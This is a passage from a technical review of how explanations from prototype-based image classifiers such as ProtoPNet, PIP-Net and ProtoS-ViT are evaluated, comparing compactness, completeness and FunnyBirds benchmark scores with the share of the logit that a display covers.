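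The CIFAR networks avoid this problem because they encode each image as a single patch, so a pair is the same as a prototype's activation. On CIFAR-10, the triangle method shortened the average list from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7, with 6.6 for correct predictions and 19.4 for incorrect ones. On CIFAR-100, it shortened the average from 897 to 323, though on a sample of the images. Part of the reduction may come from a final step that removes unneeded entries, which the top-*k* loop cannot do because it must follow the order of activation. Still, both methods were applied to the same networks and predictions, and about four fifths of the top-*k* list on CIFAR-10 was unnecessary. Even the shorter lists may be too long, because the triangle method does not account for which vectors the encoder can produce.

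This also weakens the claim that ProtoPNet's usual displays are misleading. If a display fails the test, some set of activations fits the display but gives a different prediction, though there may be no photograph with those activations. The second penguin image is invented, and neither paper searches for real pairs of photographs with the same display but different predictions. Some odd combinations can occur, however. A photograph of an emperor penguin beside a royal penguin could easily contain the beak of one and the neck patch of the other, and a guarantee for every image has to cover it.

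Soria and colleagues regard the long lists as "a key finding" about current prototype networks and not as a limitation of their method. They suggest in the workshop paper that training can leave the latent space disorganised, with no clear separation between the prototypes of different classes, and that short guarantees are then impossible. (The later paper also lists the size of the explanations among the limitations of the approach, so their position is not entirely consistent.)

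The comparison of five designs supports their view. The same test gave an average of 314 prototypes for one network and 18 for another, and a flaw in the test alone would not produce that difference. But the count also depends heavily on the kind of statement an explanation may contain. For PIP-Net's predictions on the birds, the count was 18 with a cap on the unlisted activations and about 216 without one.

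## What compactness and completeness scores measure

Few papers on prototype networks calculate guarantees. Most report a compactness score, which measures the length of an explanation, and a completeness score, which measures how much the explanation covers. Researchers use each name for several different calculations, and none of the common ones computes a logit share.

### Counting the prototypes in a prediction

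The compactness score that matters most to a user is the local size, and the rules for counting it conflict. Nauta and colleagues count a prototype in PIP-Net if it has a connection to at least one class and an activation above 0.1. They also give a narrower count of the prototypes connected to the predicted class, and Turbé and colleagues adopt this one for ProtoS-ViT. Schlinge and colleagues credit their definition to Nauta and colleagues but leave out the connections:

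local size = number of prototypes with an activation above 10% of the image's highest activation

The table compares the results on the birds. Both PIP-Nets have a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Counting rule | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, any class | 2,000 | 12 |
| Nauta and colleagues, predicted class | not given | 5 |
| Schlinge and colleagues | 1,348 | 67.7 |

Most of the prototypes in the last row add almost nothing to the predicted class's logit. In the networks that Schlinge and colleagues trained, a bird class has about 14 non-zero connections on average, both in ProtoPNet and in PIP-Net, so at most about 14 of the 1,348 or 67.7 prototypes can contribute more than a negligible amount. But on the animal attributes of AwA2, the count is too low. It is 184 for ProtoPNet, while each attribute's score depends on about 400 prototypes.

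Schlinge and colleagues take the 1,348 active prototypes as evidence that ProtoPNet classifies through a complex interplay. That is a reasonable description of the decision, because each of those prototypes adds points to its own class. But the count is little evidence of how many prototypes contribute to any one class's score.

For PIP-Net, the same rule may mostly reflect the number of patches. The count stays between 67 and 71 on all four datasets, although one has 10 classes and another has 200. These networks divide a photograph into 49 patches, and training pushes each patch towards a single prototype, so a count of about 70 is roughly 1.4 prototypes per patch. Nauta and colleagues used a finer grid of 784 patches but counted only 12 prototypes, because they ignored those not connected to any class. Schlinge and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's small local size partly to the design of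 its final layer, but their formula contains no weights, so that layer could have affected the count only through training.

The thresholds cause further differences. Under the 10% rule, a prototype with an activation of 0.6 counts if the best match in the image reaches 5 but not if it reaches 7, so one better match can shorten the list. A fixed threshold of 0.1 avoids this, but how strict it is depends on the network. In PIP-Net, 0.1 is a tenth of the highest possible activation. Under ProtoPNet's formula, every prototype within a squared distance of 9.5 would pass. ProtoS-ViT avoids both problems because the model itself sets activations below 0.1 to zero, so counting the remaining prototypes leaves out no part of the logit.

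Even an accurate count ignores how large each contribution is, so it does not determine the logit share. Suppose two photographs each have a local size of 4. The contributions are 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first and 2.5 each in the second. A display of only the largest contribution has a logit share of 97% for the first photograph and 25% for the second.

If all the contributions are positive, the count sets a minimum for the share of the score, as in ProtoS-ViT's display of four rows out of six. The count must also cover the contributions to the predicted class, which it doesn't under Schlinge and colleagues' rule.

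### Completeness as a general aim

Many papers take their definition of completeness from Co-12, a list of twelve properties of a good explanation that Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed in a 2023 review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Turbé and colleagues summarise completeness as how much of the model's behavior the explanation captures. They describe correctness as whether the explanation represents that behavior faithfully, and contrastivity as whether it picks out the parts of the image that distinguish the predicted class from others. Compactness is a separate property on the list.

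The definition does not specify what to measure, because "behavior" could mean a logit, a decision, or the response to a changed image. Nauta and Seifert call prototype networks output-complete because the full calculation is the explanation. Turbé and colleagues also invoke completeness when they object that ST-ProtoPNet displays only a few of its prototypes. Their objection concerns the logit share, but the completeness score they report for ST-ProtoPNet comes from a benchmark that does not measure it.

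### Deleting parts of artificial birds

That benchmark is *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a set of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the species differ in which of 26 part designs they combine. The researchers can delete any part from a picture and run the network again. Because every species has all five parts, a deletion never turns one species into another. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network when it is tested.

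To compare different kinds of explanation, the benchmark converts each one into two results. One is an importance score for each part. The other is a set *P* of important parts, which depends on a threshold. Two of the tests then keep or delete the parts in *P*:

preservation check = share of images that keep their predicted class when only the parts in *P* remain

deletion check = share of images that change their predicted class when the parts in *P* are gone

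A third test compares *P* with the sets of parts that are truly important. A fourth, distractibility, checks that *P* leaves out the irrelevant ones. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) describes the completeness score as the average of all four tests. The completeness scores in Turbé and colleagues' paper fit a different formula, in which distractibility counts for half and the other three tests share the rest. With that formula, an explanation that marks no parts would get about 50%, because it marks no irrelevant ones.

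Correctness has its own test, called single deletion:

SD = 1/2 + 1/2 · (average over the images of ρ)

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the importance scores of the five parts and the drops in the class's logit when each part is deleted. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are opposite. An explanation with random importance scores would therefore get about 0.5 rather than 0. The test compares only the order of the scores and drops, so it doesn't measure how much of the logit an explanation covers. An explanation that gave the parts importances of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would get a perfect score even if the corresponding logit drops were 50, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

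### Changing the benchmark for prototype networks

Researchers have to convert a prototype network's contributions into importance scores for bird parts. For ProtoPNet, the original benchmark drew a box around the region that matched each of the class's prototypes and filled it with that prototype's contribution. It then added up the boxes and summed the values inside each bird part.

Opłatek and colleagues object that a box covers too much. In one of their examples, a prototype's box contains almost the whole bird and gives the eyes an importance of 333, while the more precise similarity map gives them 0. They replace each box with the similarity map, multiplied by the prototype's class connection. They also found an error in the published code, and the correction turned out to matter more than the maps for some scores. These are the results for ProtoPNet:

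| Score | Boxes, published code | Boxes, error corrected | Similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important parts (third test) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity (contrastivity) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Large boxes mark too many parts as important, which makes the first three tests easy to pass. With the maps, scores on those tests fall and scores on the others rise. Opłatek and colleagues had reported a much larger effect before they learned of the error, including a fall in the preservation check from 0.91 to 0.40. They say their conclusions still hold, which is true of the direction of the changes. But correcting the code raised the single deletion score by 0.51, and the maps raised it by only 0.08.

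In both versions, the importance scores include all of the class's prototypes. ProtoPNet has ten per class here, and the result is the same whether a user sees three or all ten. The benchmark therefore evaluates a longer explanation than most users get.

### PIP-Net, ST-ProtoPNet and ProtoS-ViT on the benchmark

Turbé and colleagues follow Opłatek and colleagues, with one change that makes the accounting exact. They scale each similarity map so that its values add up to 1, then multiply it by the prototype's contribution. If the layer has no bias, the importance of the whole picture then adds up to the logit. They report these scores:

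| | ST-ProtoPNet | PIP-Net | ProtoS-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Prototypes for the predicted class | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Important parts (third test) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Preservation check | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Deletion check | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Distractibility | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Completeness | 70% | 62% | 92% |
| Correctness (single deletion) | 52% | 60% | 61% |
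| Contrastivity (target sensitivity) | 64% | 1% | 99% |

PIP-Net's results show that completeness on this benchmark differs from the logit share. PIP-Net uses one prototype per prediction, so a one-row display would account for nearly the whole logit. But when only the parts that this explanation marks as important are kept, the prediction stays the same for just 20% of the images. PIP-Net's completeness of 62% comes mostly from distractibility, which is higher when an explanation marks fewer irrelevant parts.

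Turbé and colleagues describe PIP-Net's contrastivity as zero (the table gives 0.01). They found its explanation was a single patch that overlapped none of the five bird parts. A patch vector in a deep encoder can take in information from the whole image, and they conclude that this one contained features from elsewhere in the picture. The patch would account for almost all of the score but show the user none of the parts that distinguish the species. When they retrained PIP-Net with a vision transformer, its accuracy rose to 99% and its preservation check to 0.43, but its contrastivity was 0.00, so the weak ConvNeXt network was not the reason for the low contrastivity.

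The correctness scores are low for all three models, corresponding to average rank correlations of 0.04 for ST-ProtoPNet, 0.20 for PIP-Net and 0.22 for ProtoS-ViT. ST-ProtoPNet's score of 52% is about what random importance scores would get, although Turbé and colleagues say the model does well on correctness.

Turbé and colleagues attribute ProtoS-ViT's low score to the fact that when a part is deleted, its prototype disappears but the remaining prototypes contribute more. Suppose the beak contributes 12 points, and deleting it raises the other contributions by 5. The logit then falls by 7, even though the beak contributed exactly 12 in the original picture. They note that this compensation lowers the test score but helps the model recognise damaged birds. A list of contributions can therefore add up to the whole logit and still predict the effect of deletions badly.

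Researchers still use these scores for new models. *ProtoQuant* reports *FunnyBirds* completeness, correctness and contrastivity alongside purity.

### A high score with a small logit share

The opposite of PIP-Net's result is also possible. A hypothetical network has 20 prototypes for a class, four for each of five bird parts, all connected to the class with weight 1. Each prototype responds only to its own part, and deleting a part reduces the activations of its four prototypes to zero without changing the others.

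| Part | Activation of each prototype | Contribution of all four | Fall in the logit after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Wings | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Tail | 2.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Eyes | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Feet | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | 40 | |

The importance scores rank the parts in the same order as the falls in the logit, so single deletion gives a perfect score. Suppose the only serious rival has 12 points, all from the eyes and feet, and the benchmark counts a part as important if it has more than 18% of the total importance. *P* then contains the beak, wings and tail. With only these parts left, the class has 30 points and the rival has 0, so the explanation passes the preservation check. Without them, the class has 10 points and the rival has 12, so it also passes the deletion check.

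A display of the three largest contributions shows three beak prototypes and neither the wings nor the tail. These prototypes supply 9 of the 40 points, a logit share of 22.5%. A one-row display would lower the share to 7.5%, but every benchmark score would stay the same because the calculation uses all 20 prototypes. Running the tests on only the displayed prototypes would make the scores depend on the display. *P* would then contain only the beak. Keeping only the beak would preserve the prediction, by 12 points to 0, but deleting it would leave the class ahead by 28 to 12, so the display would fail the deletion check.

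Deleting prototypes instead of bird parts does not measure the logit share either. Atote and Sanchez (2024), in *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) for Explainable Image Classification via Prototypes*, randomly removed half of each class's prototypes from ProtoPNets that classify real birds. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points across four encoders. If a class's ten prototypes contribute about equally, this removes about half of every logit, but most predictions stay the same because the other classes' logits are halved too.

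Atote and Sanchez also propose a "faithfulness score", which averages each test image's highest logit over a class, counting it as negative when the prediction is wrong. Doubling every weight in the final layer would double this score without changing any prediction or logit share.

### Whether a heat map covers its prototype

Schlinge and colleagues use "output-completeness" for tests of the picture in a single row of the explanation. They take one of the five most activated prototypes and compute a heat map of the pixels that affect its activation. They keep the strongest 5% of the pixels, draw a box around them, and add random noise everywhere outside the box. If the heat map has found all the relevant pixels, the noise should make little difference. One of their six measures is

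similarity change = |activation before − activation after| / activation before

If the noise reduces an activation from 4 to 3.4, the change is 15%. The other measures include how far the best-matching patch moves and how much the box shifts.

All six measures leave out the final layer. A heat map can cover every pixel that contributes to a prototype's activation even if that prototype supplies only 2% of the logit or has no connection to the predicted class. In this kind of output-completeness, the "output" is the activation of one prototype, whereas Nauta and Seifert mean the output of the model.

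On the birds, Schlinge and colleagues found the best agreement between heat maps and activations in PIP-Net, followed by ProtoPNet. This seems to contradict PIP-Net's contrastivity of zero. Turbé and colleagues offer a possible explanation in their criticism of a related test, which alters the pixels outside the highlighted region to cause as much change as possible. They argue that such tests measure a network's robustness to altered pixels, and that a robust network need not store information in the right place. PIP-Net's alignment error trains it to ignore small alterations, so its activations could resist noise even if they depend on distant parts of the bird. This explanation remains a conjecture because the two results come from different datasets and differently trained networks.

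### Contributions that add up to the output

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a definition of completeness that is much closer to the logit share. It comes from research on attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs. A method satisfies the completeness axiom if

sum of all attributions = output for this input − output for a baseline input

For images, the baseline might be a picture with every pixel set to a neutral value. Wolf and colleagues recommend Shapley values, a concept from game theory, because they always satisfy this axiom. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added to those already present, across all possible orders of adding the inputs.

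In a linear final layer, if the inputs are activations and the baseline sets them all to zero, each prototype's Shapley value equals its contribution, which is its activation multiplied by its class connection. The full scoring sheet therefore satisfies the axiom, but a display that omits rows generally does not. If the baseline is the average activation, a prototype for a missing crest gets a negative attribution.

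Wolf and colleagues show that ProtoPNet's heat maps do not satisfy the axiom. The activation comes from one patch, but the heat map displays the values of all 49. If the best patch has a similarity of 4 and the other 48 have 0.7 each, the values add up to 37.6, while the activation is only 4. A heat map may also highlight the wrong part of the image. In their counterexample, two small convolutional layers move a signal from the top left corner of an image to the bottom right corner of the grid, so the enlarged map highlights a corner that had no effect.

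Their own method, ProtoPFaith, divides the distance between a prototype and its nearest patch among the pixels of the image, using approximate Shapley values. It also gives each prototype a score for its contribution to the logarithm of the predicted probability. To make these scores add up, the method subtracts an equal part of a term that contains all the classes' scores from each of the class's own prototypes:

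contribution of prototype *k* = −weight × distance − (log *R*) / *K*

Here *K* is the number of prototypes in the class, and *R* is the sum of *e* raised to each class's logit. Unlike a logit, the prototype scores depend on the rival classes, but the equal division does not show which rival prototypes were responsible. The scores can rank a class's own prototypes. They do not give useful percentages, because the logarithm of a probability approaches zero as the probability approaches one, and dividing a prototype's score by a total near zero can give a percentage of any size.

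### Numbers that would measure the display

Four numbers would show directly how much of the score the displayed prototypes carry. One is the logit share. For a shown set *S* on one photograph, the other three are:

omitted support = sum of the positive contributions outside *S*

omitted opposition = sum of the negative contributions outside *S*

margin covered = sum over *S* of activation × (connection to the predicted class − connection to the runner-up) / margin over the runner-up

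The opening six-prototype example, with a logit of 6.6 and a margin of 7.05, shows why one number is not enough. Prototypes A, B, C and D support the predicted class, while E and F support its rival.

| Display | Logit share | Omitted support | Omitted opposition | Margin covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 114% | 1.0 | −1.9 | 160% |
| A, B, E | 67% | 3.0 | −0.8 | 70% |

The first display's logit share exceeds 100% because the display omits the contributions that oppose the prediction. The margin covered is the only one of the four numbers that does not depend on how the weights are written.

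Researchers could calculate all four numbers from activations and weights they already have, without new training or user studies, though none of the four guarantees the decision. Turbé and colleagues print the logit share on ProtoS-ViT's individual score sheets, but their results tables do not give its average over a test set. An average would also need a measure of spread, such as the share that 95% of photographs exceed, because a few rows may cover most of the score for an easy image and very little for a difficult one. The result would also depend on how many rows the display has and how it ranks them, so a paper would have to state both.
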